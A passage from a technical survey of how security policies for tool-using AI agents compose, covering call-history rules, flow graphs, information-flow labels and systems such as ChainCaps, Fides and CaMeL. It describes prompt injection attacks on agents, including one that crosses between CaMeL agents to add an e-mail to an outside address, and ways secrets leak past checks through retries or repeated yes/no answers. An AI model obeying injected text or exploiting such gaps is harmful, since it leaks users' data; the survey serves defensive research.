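where T is the set of tools. The value of ρ(t1, t2) determines whether the agent may call tool t2 after tool t1 in the same run. For this to work, software has to compare each new call with every earlier one. If it compared only neighbouring calls, the template step would separate the query from the post, and the report would get through.

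Setting ρ(query, post) to "deny" stops the forbidden report, but it also blocks the staff report and the price list, because the table contains only the names of tools. The company can fix this by splitting its two tools into four: query customers, query prices, post to staff and post to partners. The table then needs to deny only "query customers" followed by "post to partners", which blocks the forbidden report and allows the other two jobs.

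It fails when the harm takes three calls. Suppose the agent can also add guests to the staff channel, and new guests can read the channel's history. If the agent queries customers, posts the report to staff and then adds a consultant, the consultant can read the report. But every pair of these calls has a harmless use:

- **Query customers, then post to staff:** this is Alice's monthly report.
- **Query customers, then add a guest:** the agent looks up a contract, then adds a consultant to a channel that contains no records.
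- **Post to staff, then add a guest:** the agent posts an agenda, then adds the consultant who is coming to the meeting.

If the table allows all three pairs, it also allows the full sequence, but denying any of them blocks a harmless job. The guest's access is a joint precondition like the one in Spera's example, but with three members instead of two. A table of triples would cover this case, but not a ban that needs four members.

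Acharya and Gupta call their composition policies a first step and combine them with other protections, such as tracking where data goes. They estimate that the whole framework would add 4 to 9 milliseconds per call, but they have not built it.

### Rules over the history of calls

A rule written in a logic language can have as many conditions as it needs. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". In that style, the rule about guests could be:

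```
Deny(a) :- AddsGuest(a, c), PostsTo(p, c), Before(p, a),
           ReadsCustomers(r), Before(r, p).
```

This rule blocks an action *a* that adds a guest to channel *c* if an earlier action *p* posted to *c* and a still earlier action *r* read customer records. Each of the three harmless jobs fails to meet one of these conditions, so the rule allows them all. A second rule has to cover the opposite order, in which the guest is already in the channel when the agent posts the report.

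Palumbo and colleagues give an example rule that blocks any action that sends data outside, depends on sensitive data, and has been influenced by untrusted input. The rule captures Willison's lethal trifecta, a three-way condition that a table of pairs could not express.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how much such rules matter. In its main example, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools pass inspection, and the task permits each call. A rule still blocks the workflow because the agent reads sensitive data (the source) before updating an outside service (the sink).

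Ravindran and Deochake wrote the same policy as logic rules, as ordinary program code and as instructions for a language model. All three versions correctly classified 20 scenarios, made up of 12 single calls and eight workflows. The workflows included reading credentials before using the network, and deleting something locally before spreading the change elsewhere. They then removed the reasoning about sources and sinks from the program code. The code still classified all 12 single calls correctly, but it got four of the eight workflows wrong, each time allowing one that the policy forbids, and its overall accuracy fell to 80%.

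The perfect scores are weak evidence about other workflows because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the scenarios and the rules together. The result without the rules is more useful because it shows that software can judge each call correctly in isolation and still miss half of the workflows.

Rules like these catch the forbidden report no matter how many steps come between the query and the post. But they rely on the order of steps rather than on whether data has moved, so they also block harmless messages. For example, if the agent reads customer records in the morning, it can't post the office's holiday hours to partners in the afternoon.

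### Rules over a graph of flows

SEAgent records which components have passed information to one another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mandatory access control, a long-established approach in which the system applies central rules that individual programs cannot relax. SEAgent builds a graph whose points are users, agents, tools and databases, and adds an arrow when an agent calls a tool, a tool returns a result, or one agent messages another.

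Each tool has labels, such as whether its results are personal and how sensitive its operation is. A rule specifies a path through the graph, conditions on the labels, and what to do when both match. One of SEAgent's rules blocks the e-mail tool if a path leads to it from a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data, whatever lies between the two. Alice's company could adapt this rule by replacing the e-mail tool with the posting tool and adding a condition that the channel is the partner channel.

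The graph helps most when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent reads records, another fills in templates and a third posts messages. If the records agent sends its results to the template agent, which sends the report to the posting agent, the graph has a path from the records to the post, and SEAgent blocks the post. If the posting agent has received nothing from the other two, the graph has no such path, and the agent can announce the holiday hours. The graph doesn't help when a single agent does all three jobs, because it connects every result the agent reads to everything the agent does next.

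On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated prompt injection attacks, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, so their results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would have blocked. On that second benchmark, SEAgent raised no false alarms in tasks that used one or two tools, but did in two of the tasks that used three or more (5.13%). In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled as unfiltered content, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. SEAgent's checks took about 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

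SEAgent's labels are fixed in advance, which Ji and colleagues name as a limitation. If the staff channel is labeled "internal" and someone adds a guest, the label becomes wrong. The database tool also keeps its "personal" label when it returns only prices, which would block the price list. Labels attached to the data could distinguish prices from personal data.

SEAgent also clears its graph after each round of conversation and restores the connections only for earlier material the agent recalls from memory. If the agent saves the report to a shared folder in one round and opens the file in the next, the new path would begin at the file tool. If that tool has no "personal" label, the rule will not match.

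### When adding a rule cannot weaken the others

Alice's company will have many policies, so it matters whether adding one can break another. Gong and Qian's merger showed that access policies that are secure on their own can be insecure when combined. *Verifying Security Policies using Host Attributes* (Diekmann, Posselt and colleagues, 2014) presents a form of rule for computer networks that avoids this problem.

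They describe a network's policy as a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of computers and E is the set of permitted connections. A security invariant is a condition m that the graph has to meet, such as "the database has no connection to the internet". The network is acceptable only if it meets every invariant at once:

m1(G) and m2(G) and … and mk(G).

An administrator who adds an invariant can rule out more networks but can't make a forbidden one acceptable, because all the earlier invariants still have to hold. Similarly, adding a condition to a macaroon can narrow the access it grants but not widen it, because the service checks every condition. Gong and Qian's problem arose because each new link added a connection, whereas an invariant can only forbid connections.

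Diekmann and colleagues also require every invariant to be monotonic, which means that a network that meets the invariant must still meet it if some of its connections are removed. An administrator can then fix a violation of one invariant by removing connections, without breaking any of the others. The researchers' software uses this to build a policy automatically, starting with every possible connection and removing those that violate an invariant. If the invariants conflict, it may remove every connection, which is secure but useless.

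Some sensible requirements are not monotonic. Suppose the company also requires that every query for customer records goes to an audit log. Removing the connection to the log, perhaps to satisfy a confidentiality rule, would break this requirement. For this reason, Diekmann and colleagues leave out requirements that something must keep working.

Violations are also much easier to repair when a rule checks connections between pairs of computers than when it checks whole paths. *Provably Secure Networks* (Diekmann, 2017) shows that a pairwise rule has exactly one smallest set of connections to remove, and software can find it quickly. A ban on indirect access can have many such sets. If A may not reach C through B, removing either A → B or B → C fixes the violation. The number of choices can grow exponentially, much as it did with Gong and Qian's links.

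### Exceptions and overrides

An agent's rules compose in the same way if each rule can only block actions and every action must pass all the rules. In many policy languages, features added for convenience break this property.

When several rules match, SEAgent applies the most specific one. Some rules ask the user to decide. If the user answers "Always allow this pattern", SEAgent creates a permanent rule for that exact path and gives it priority. If Alice approves the path from the database to the staff channel, and the company later adds a general ban because guests have joined, her earlier approval overrides the ban.

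Palumbo and colleagues avoid this by letting any denial override any permission. But they also allow rules with "not", such as one that blocks a protected call if it has not been approved. Adding a new way to obtain approval, perhaps for expense claims, will then let through some calls that the rule used to block. ToolGuardian's rule about sources and sinks has a similar exception for workflows that someone has listed as safe.

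Some systems let one check overrule another. In *PACE* (2026), a component that combines several checks can restore a call that one of them blocked. Other exceptions depend on a tool that may fail. For example, a policy might allow a document to leave once software has removed its sensitive parts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) accounts for the chance that the software misses something, based on the software's past failures. If it failed on one report in 100, a company that sent 500 reports a year would leak sensitive information in about five of them.

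Companies need exceptions, but they can limit each one to a single rule. In the network model, each invariant has its own list of trusted computers, which may pass on information that other computers may not. Trusting a computer under one invariant doesn't relax the others. Alice's company could do the same by writing "except reports the legal team has approved" into the rule on customer records, and it would then have to recheck only that rule.

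### Stating what each component needs

Even a correct rule depends on other components. Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee requires the software to check every action before it takes effect and to receive accurate facts about events and their connections. The ban on adding guests fails if an employee adds one directly in the chat service, because the agent made no call for the software to check.

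An assume-guarantee specification makes such conditions part of each component's description. It states what the component needs from the others and what it guarantees as long as those needs are met. For Alice's report, the specifications might look like this, where the monitor is the software that applies the rules:

| Component | What it needs from the others | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
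| Database tool | Nothing | It correctly reports whether a result contains customer records |
| Template tool | Nothing | It returns the finished report and sends nothing elsewhere |
| Chat service | The monitor answers its requests | It gets the monitor's approval before letting an outsider read a channel |
| Monitor | Every tool call reaches it first, and the other three guarantees hold | Neither the agent nor a change of members lets outsiders read customer records in a channel |

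The table leaves out the language model because its behavior is not guaranteed in any way. Palumbo and colleagues likewise assume that an agent may attempt any action, for any reason.

Suppose the chat service's developers want to add guest links, which let anyone with the link join a channel. The company admits a new feature only if the other components provide what the feature needs and the feature preserves every guarantee they rely on. Guest links fail this test because an outsider could join without the monitor's approval. The developers can fix this by having the chat service get the monitor's approval each time someone uses a link. They don't need to know about the database or the report template.

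The same test would have caught the problem with the forwarded e-mail. Encrypt depended on decrypted messages staying on the receiver's machine, but nobody had written this down. If Encrypt's specification had included this requirement, Forward would have failed the test, even with neither specification mentioning the other feature. This partly answers Apel and colleagues' worry that every feature's specification would have to account for every other feature.

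This method can fail when two components rely on each other. In the earlier example, an MCP server and a calendar company each left it to the other to check a token. Each could correctly guarantee that it would accept only valid requests, as long as the other had checked them. Their needs and guarantees would match, but neither would check the token. At least one of them has to guarantee the check without assuming that the other has done it.

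A guarantee can also be false. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source, and *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they behave as documented. Ravindran and Deochake tested whether inspection could catch tools that don't match their descriptions, using eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones whose descriptions matched those of harmless originals. Their logic rules classified half of the 16 correctly from the descriptions alone. When they also ran the tools and recorded what they did, accuracy rose to 88%. The rules then rejected six of the malicious tools but let in the other two with restrictions or a warning. They also restricted all eight harmless tools.

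Acharya and Gupta say that proving secure tools remain secure when combined is an open problem, because MCP tools communicate in natural language and models behave unpredictably. Specifications like those in the table avoid part of this difficulty by covering only the ordinary software around the model, but they still can't include a need that nobody has thought of.

### Who writes the rules?

The checks run in milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond. Ravindran and Deochake found that their rule-solving software added almost no delay, and that most of the effort was the human work of choosing terms, writing rules, defining exceptions and checking the results.

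The effort of writing permission rules depends on their form. A table covering every ordered pair of 50 tools has 2,500 entries, and adding one more tool requires another 101. If the rules use labels instead, someone labels the new tool once and the existing rules apply to it. Ji and colleagues think the tools' developers should assign the labels. In their own tests, a language model assigned them and people corrected them.

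With AC4A, the application's developer normally writes the code that maps each call to the permissions it needs. Outsiders can also write this code for a website, as Sharma and Grossman did for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the site can make it out of date. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the biggest practical limitation of their system. If a mapping is wrong, AC4A will enforce the wrong permission.

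Experts also make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Diekmann and colleagues asked 15 network professionals to design a policy for an imaginary aircraft network with ten devices. The policy had to allow as many connections as possible without violating three security requirements. The median policy from the five most experienced participants permitted one forbidden connection and left out five acceptable ones. For the five novices, the figures were four and 11. The researchers' software could derive the correct policy from the three requirements and a few facts about the devices.

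Language models can take over some of this work. Sapien uses one to write a new policy for each task from only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text the agent reads later can't influence the policy. The policy lists permitted sequences of calls, such as "query customers, fill in the template, post to staff". Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether each policy would still allow the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they ruled out about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without Sapien.

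But Sapien doesn't check whether the request itself is allowed. If an employee asks the agent to post customer records to partners, the policy for that task will permit it. To ban this, the company needs a separate policy, and the agent should act only when both policies allow it. A mistake in the task's policy can then block useful work or permit too much within the company's limits, but it can't override the company's ban.

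## Can information be kept from spreading as it passes through tools?

Rules based on the history of an agent's calls can block harmless messages, such as one giving the office's holiday hours, because they depend on the order of the calls rather than on where the data went. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference.

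### Comparing two runs

Suppose Alice's agent does the same job twice. Her request, the web pages and the public files are identical both times, but the salary list contains different numbers. Noninterference requires everything an outsider can see to be identical too. If out(s, p) is what the outsider sees when the secret input is s and the public input is p, then

out(s, p) = out(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

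This rules out indirect leaks as well as copying. Suppose the agent sends partners a greeting only when the chief executive earns over a million dollars. The greeting contains no salary, but it appears in one run and not in the other, so it leaks something about the list.

The equation only makes sense for a system that always does the same thing with the same inputs. Many systems don't, because events can happen in a different order each time and language models choose their words partly at random. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes a looser version called deducibility security. It requires that whatever an outsider sees could have happened with any secret inputs, so the outsider can't rule any out.

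### Two secure machines that leak together

Their co-author McCullough found that a combination of systems can lack such a property even when each system has it. In the example from *Romulus*, machine A receives and sends secret messages and counts both kinds. At some point it sends the public message "stop", then announces publicly whether its count was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret messages A received, because A can also send a secret message at any time, which changes whether the count is odd or even. Machine B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" instead of sending it.

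Now connect them, so that each machine's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between the machines counts once on each side:

| Secret messages | A's count | B's count | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from A to B | 1 | 1 | odd, odd |
| One from A to B, and one from outside to A | 2 | 1 | even, odd |

The announcements agree as long as no secret message arrives from outside, so if they differ, an outsider can infer that at least one did. Each machine's own messages had hidden the ones it received, but once the machines are connected, both count the messages that either one sends, so those messages cancel out when the announcements are compared.

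*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) uses another of McCullough's examples to show how a malicious program inside a system could use a flaw like this to send data out. Two components process secret messages, and each may report publicly that none are waiting. If each component works fast enough, its report appears half the time whatever the malicious program does, so neither component leaks anything alone. But when they are connected in a loop, a secret message can circulate so that one component or the other is always processing it. The two reports then never appear together, whereas without the message they appear together a quarter of the time. An outsider who watches the reports learns about a sixth of a bit per attempt, and the program can keep making attempts.

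### Why loops cause trouble

McLean concludes that "feedback is the culprit". Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, that is, when nothing one system sends to another influences what comes back to it. They also gave a way to connect systems that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness. If each system satisfies it separately, the connected system always satisfies it too. Machine B violates restrictiveness. If a secret message reaches B immediately before "stop", B has no time to send a disguising message, so its announcement changes. Deducibility security permits this because B could have behaved differently at some other time, but restrictiveness requires that a secret input never change any part of a machine's state that affects its later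 public behaviour.

Restrictiveness compares two copies of a machine that differ only in their secret information. If they receive the same public inputs, they must still differ only in secret information afterwards. Any public output one copy can produce, the other must also be able to produce, and the resulting states must again differ only in secret information. The property survives when machines A and B are connected because, if A sends B a public message, A's copy can send the same message to B's copy, so both pairs still match. A secret message from A leaves the public part of B's state unchanged. For the deterministic machines in the original definition of noninterference, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so connecting systems can break noninterference only when they can behave in more than one way.

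McLean's general account covers many such properties at once. Take any two possible runs of a system, and combine the secret inputs of the first with the public inputs and outputs of the second. Generalised noninterference requires some possible run to have this combination. A stricter property, separability, requires the secret outputs of the first run to fit in as well, so that the secret and public sides are completely independent. McLean then worked out what happens when two systems that both have one of these properties are connected:

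| Connection | Separability | Generalised noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Survives | Survives |
| One feeds the other | Survives | Survives |
| Each feeds the other | Survives | Can fail |

Feedback causes failures because it rules out some possible runs. Each system's outputs must match the other's inputs at every step, and the combined run that the property requires may be among those ruled out. Making a system more predictable can also remove runs that the property requires. For example, a system that might output anything, whatever its secret input, reveals nothing about that input. If the system is restricted to always publishing the input, it still does only what it could have done before, but it now leaks the whole secret.

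Separability is simple and survives every connection in the table, but it suits only systems in which public events never affect secret ones. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, found that McLean's account could not explain why some other properties compose. Mantel reproved many of the earlier results from a single lemma and used that lemma to find a weaker property that still survives every connection.

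None of these papers is about AI agents, but an agent's loop seems to be a system with feedback, because the model uses the result of each tool call to choose the next one. If so, showing that each tool satisfies noninterference on its own would not show that the whole agent does. Every part of the loop, including the model, would need something like restrictiveness, but a secret may affect anything the model writes after reading it.

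### A budget for each piece of data

The best-developed systems for agents mostly guarantee something weaker than noninterference. They track data as it moves between tools and stop it from reaching the wrong place. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a summary for executives. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both, and e-mails the summary to a distribution list. It has permission for all four calls, but the e-mail sends salary data outside the group meant to have it.

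ChainCaps is a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It gives every value a budget, which is the set of sinks the value may still reach. Each entry in a budget pairs an operation with a scope, such as sending e-mail to addresses in the payroll department. Permission for a wide scope includes permission for any narrower scope within it.

The budgets come from a manifest, a description that somebody writes for each tool. It sets the initial budget of any data that enters through the tool, written Init(o) for a source o. It also sets Pass(t), the largest budget that the output of tool t may have. When t uses the values x1 to xk to produce a new value y, ChainCaps computes

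B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ … ∩ B(xk).

So y may reach a sink only if the tool's manifest and every value used to produce y allow it. Before a call to tool t with arguments a that sends or changes something, ChainCaps works out which permission the call needs, written Req(t, a). It allows the call only if that permission is in the budget of every value that contributed to the arguments.

For the salary e-mail, suppose the company sets the first two rows of this table and the summarising tool's manifest adds no restrictions. The third row then follows from the formula:

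| Value | Show to Alice | E-mail payroll | E-mail the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | yes | yes | no |
| Web benchmarks | yes | yes | yes |
| Summary of both | yes | yes | no |

The agent can show Alice the summary or send it to payroll, but ChainCaps blocks the e-mail to the list. Translating the summary or adding more public text doesn't lift the block, because each step can only remove sinks from the budget. A summary of the benchmarks alone could still go to everyone. The formula works like the audience-intersection rule for chat rooms, with sinks in place of documents.

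This calculation assumes that ChainCaps can track which values went into the summary. That is easy when the agent passes a file to a summarising tool, but not when the model reads the spreadsheet and writes the e-mail itself. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the model's whole context. Each value the model reads narrows this budget, and everything the model writes afterwards inherits it. This is deliberately cautious, because ChainCaps can't determine which words in the context influenced an answer. Once the agent has read the salaries, it can't e-mail the list about the holiday hours either, at least until the context budget is reset.

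Jiang and colleagues prove what they call non-amplification. If ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, then the permission the call needs was in the initial budget of every source that contributed to it:

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every contributing source o.

The proof traces data forward from its sources. A value read directly from a source has that source's initial budget. Every later step takes an intersection, which can't add permissions, so a derived value's budget lies within the initial budget of each of its sources. If the call passes the check, the permission it needs is in that budget and therefore in each of those initial budgets. Combining data can only remove permissions, whereas combining capabilities in Spera's model could create a forbidden one.

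### Testing the budgets

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 containing attacks and 26 harmless. Five models ran each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 25–68% of attempts without ChainCaps and 0–4.8% with it. Agents using ChainCaps still completed 96–100% of the harmless work. The checks added about 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call.

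Most of the remaining attacks moved data in ways ChainCaps can't detect. For example, an agent may write a script that runs later, or pass data between commands inside a shell. The data then moves without an MCP call, so these cases need a limit at a lower level, such as a sandbox.

The researchers wrote the 82 tasks themselves and focused them on the failure that ChainCaps addresses, so the rates don't show how often ordinary agents leak data. They also replayed 46 attacks adapted from other benchmarks, and ChainCaps blocked them all. Newer models have since replaced the five tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. This matters less for the blocking than for how often agents attempt a leak or find another way to finish a blocked task, because ordinary software does the blocking.

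The quality of the manifests mattered far more than the choice of model:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance (naive manifests) | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor manifests therefore let most attacks through and also blocked half of the legitimate work. The theorem still holds in all three rows, because it guarantees only that data never gains permissions it did not start with, whether or not those starting permissions were right.

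Even with good manifests, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of harder, harmless tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%, but a reset is only safe if the model's context and memory are cleared too. Otherwise, the agent could repeat a salary it read in the previous task.

### Labels and hidden variables

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that labels each value with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

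Fides can enforce two policies before a call:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to make the call.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

The first policy could easily make an agent useless, because one e-mail from a stranger would taint its context and block every important action afterwards. Fides therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. If Alice asks the agent to send Bob a summary of her latest e-mails, the planning model passes the variable containing them to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planning model gets the summary back in another variable and sends it to Bob without reading any of the text. A malicious e-mail could still distort the summary, but couldn't make the agent call a tool.

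In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on what a message contains. The planner can open the variable that holds the message, but this taints its context. It can instead query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether any e-mail requests a meeting. A yes or no leaves little room for an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

Whether Fides would stop the salary e-mail depends on how the company combines the policies. If the e-mail must satisfy both, Fides blocks it because some people on the list are not allowed to read salaries. Costa and colleagues also describe a weaker setting that requires only a trusted action. Under this setting, if Alice asked for the e-mail herself and the web text stayed in a variable, Fides would let the salaries go out, on the assumption that she meant to send them.

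In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a basic agent carried out 152 injected instructions, and Fides with its policies enabled carried out none. But the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used that field. An operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, so this result shows how well Fides works when its labels are right.

The policies also blocked legitimate work. The basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without policies and 37.5% with them, while Fides completed 52.5% with them. Many of these tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trusted-action policy is meant to prevent.

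A fairer comparison may be with an agent that asks a person before every important action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using OpenAI's o3-mini. Without any human approval, the basic agent could complete 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks and Fides 50.1%. Prudentia, the paper's extension of Fides, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the policies so it could plan around them. Prudentia can also ask a person to declare a piece of data trustworthy. If a harmless e-mail contains ten things to do, Alice can then approve the e-mail once instead of ten separate actions.

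Jiang and colleagues report that, on recorded runs of GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks and an imitation of Fides blocked 16.1%. The imitation gave each value a single sensitivity label, whereas the real Fides can label a value with a set of readers. They acknowledge this difference and present the result as a comparison of two kinds of policy rather than two complete systems.

### A plan made before the data arrives

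CaMeL also separates a planning model from a quarantined one, but its planning model never receives the results of tool calls. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it writes a complete Python program from only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Special software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a policy before each call. A stranger's text can end up inside a message but can't add a step to the program.

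A fixed plan would not by itself stop the salary e-mail, because sending the summary is part of the plan, so CaMeL also needs a data policy. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks when its policy checks are turned on.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not compose. They connected three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. An orchestrator received the request, a second agent read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack, but the database contained an injected instruction.

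1. The database agent returned the records without its planning model reading them.
2. The orchestrator had them summarised, also without its planning model reading them.
3. The orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added an e-mail to an outside address.

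CaMeL worked correctly inside every agent. But each agent trusts its user, and the messaging agent's user was another agent passing on a stranger's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that some request will let untrusted data determine an agent's plan whenever agents can call one another as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another.

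The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, so a data policy can still apply to them at the receiving agent.

They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so by crossing from one agent to another, as in the example. The difference is small because most of the benchmark's attacks don't take that route, but the counterexample shows that an attacker who knows about it can use it.

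The benchmark is less informative about newer models. Attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded even without CaMeL, and attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are immune, since attacks adapted to the model have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. Most failures occurred because a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which the plan did not include.

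### Leaks through choices

A choice can reveal a secret even when no secret data moves, as with the cheerful greeting to partners. Fides is not guaranteed to stop such leaks. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers data moving directly from a secret source to a public place, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because once an agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could do almost nothing publicly visible. ChainCaps would block the greeting if the model had read the salary list, since the context budget limits whatever the model sends afterwards. But Jiang and colleagues also limit their claims to direct flows.

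CaMeL tries to cover choices as well, and would refuse to send the greeting from inside a condition that depends on salaries. Garby and colleagues found two gaps. One involves steps that the program skips. Suppose a program marks every customer as rich at the start, then removes the mark if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, and the mark keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so secret or untrusted values might sometimes get past its checks.

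The other gap is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, in ordinary software that tries again when a policy stops a program. Whether the policy stops the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this by not retrying. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of Python makes such gaps harder to find, because features such as exceptions make a program's information flows difficult to analyse in advance.

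Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a fixed plan runs. The planner has approved every branch, but not necessarily for the situation an attacker creates. This matters more as plans get longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer's screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, 24 of which depended on a model's answer, compared with about four and two on AgentDojo.

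If the planning model reads the data itself, software has no program branches to inspect. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may paraphrase or translate a stranger's text, or let it influence a later action without repeating any of it. Ordinary tracking tools, which follow values through a computer's memory, miss these effects. The paper's tool tries to reconstruct such influences afterwards, which can help an investigator but can't stop the action.

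Garby and colleagues show that noninterference is possible for agents if they run inside a language designed for it, such as their LLMbda. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. An agent can ask about secret or untrusted data in a copy of the conversation, then discard the copy, so the original keeps its less restrictive label. They give a machine-checked proof that changing a secret doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. The theorem compares probabilities rather than single runs because the model's answers are partly random.

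The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes while the program is running. It therefore covers two LLMbda agents as a whole when they run as one program, which avoids McCullough's problem. The theorem does not cover what an outside service does with data after receiving it. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, an LLMbda agent with its checks always on completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

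### Who decides what the labels should be?

All these guarantees depend on descriptions that people write. CaMeL's planning model needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool in their tests. Adding it takes little work, and a mistake will usually make a task fail visibly. A mistake in a security label is more dangerous because everything may appear to work. If somebody labels the salary spreadsheet as public, ChainCaps, Fides and CaMeL will all let the summary go to the whole list.

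More expressive policies make this harder. Simple labels allow one rule for the whole system, such as never sending data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. *SPA* (2026) notes that some agents use more detailed rules for each tool, which can express policies that labels can't. But the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

A tool can also do something its description omits. ChainCaps includes a checker for common manifest mistakes, such as overly broad scopes, and it blocks tools whose effects it doesn't recognise. Neither measure protects against a malicious tool that hides what it does, and Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewing or sandboxing such tools. Fides and CaMeL also assume that tools are trustworthy.

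### Letting some information out

Some restricted information has to be released, such as the average that Alice wants to publish from the salary list. If a system forbids all such releases, known as declassification, people will look for ways around it.

ChainCaps permits declassification through a signed token that works once, for one particular call with data from particular sources. If Alice approves sending the average to the list, the agent can't reuse her approval to send the individual salaries. But ChainCaps can't check whether she was right to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia to ask about individual calls rather than ask for data to be declassified in general, because whether it is appropriate to reveal something depends on who will receive it and why.

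Fides can also make an exception for small answers, such as yes or no, because each one reveals little. Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run afterwards can't tell a harmless exception from a real leak. Small answers can also add up. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one salary among about a million possible amounts, so a policy that permits each answer separately can leak the whole salary. A safer policy would limit the total information released about each secret, counting the answers given to every agent that can ask about it.

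LLMbda makes exceptions easier to find, since a program can change a label only through an explicit instruction. Labels have separate parts for secrecy and trust, and Garby and colleagues prove that an exception to one leaves the guarantee for the other intact. For example, if Alice declares a stranger's spreadsheet trustworthy, the agent may act on its contents, but the salary list stays just as secret.

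## How can combinations of features be tested before release?

Rules and labels protect data only if the software applies them correctly whichever features people have switched on. Teams can rarely test every combination. A product with 20 on/off features has 2^20, or 1,048,576, configurations, which would take a single machine about two years to test at one minute each.

Many failures need only two features, such as call waiting and call forwarding. Twenty features make just 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), so there are 760 pair settings to test. A single test covers 190 of them, one for each pair, because it turns each of the 20 features on or off.

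### Every pair in eight tests

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every setting of every group of a chosen size. For pairs of 20 features, eight tests are enough:

- In test 1, every feature is off.
- In test 2, every feature is on.
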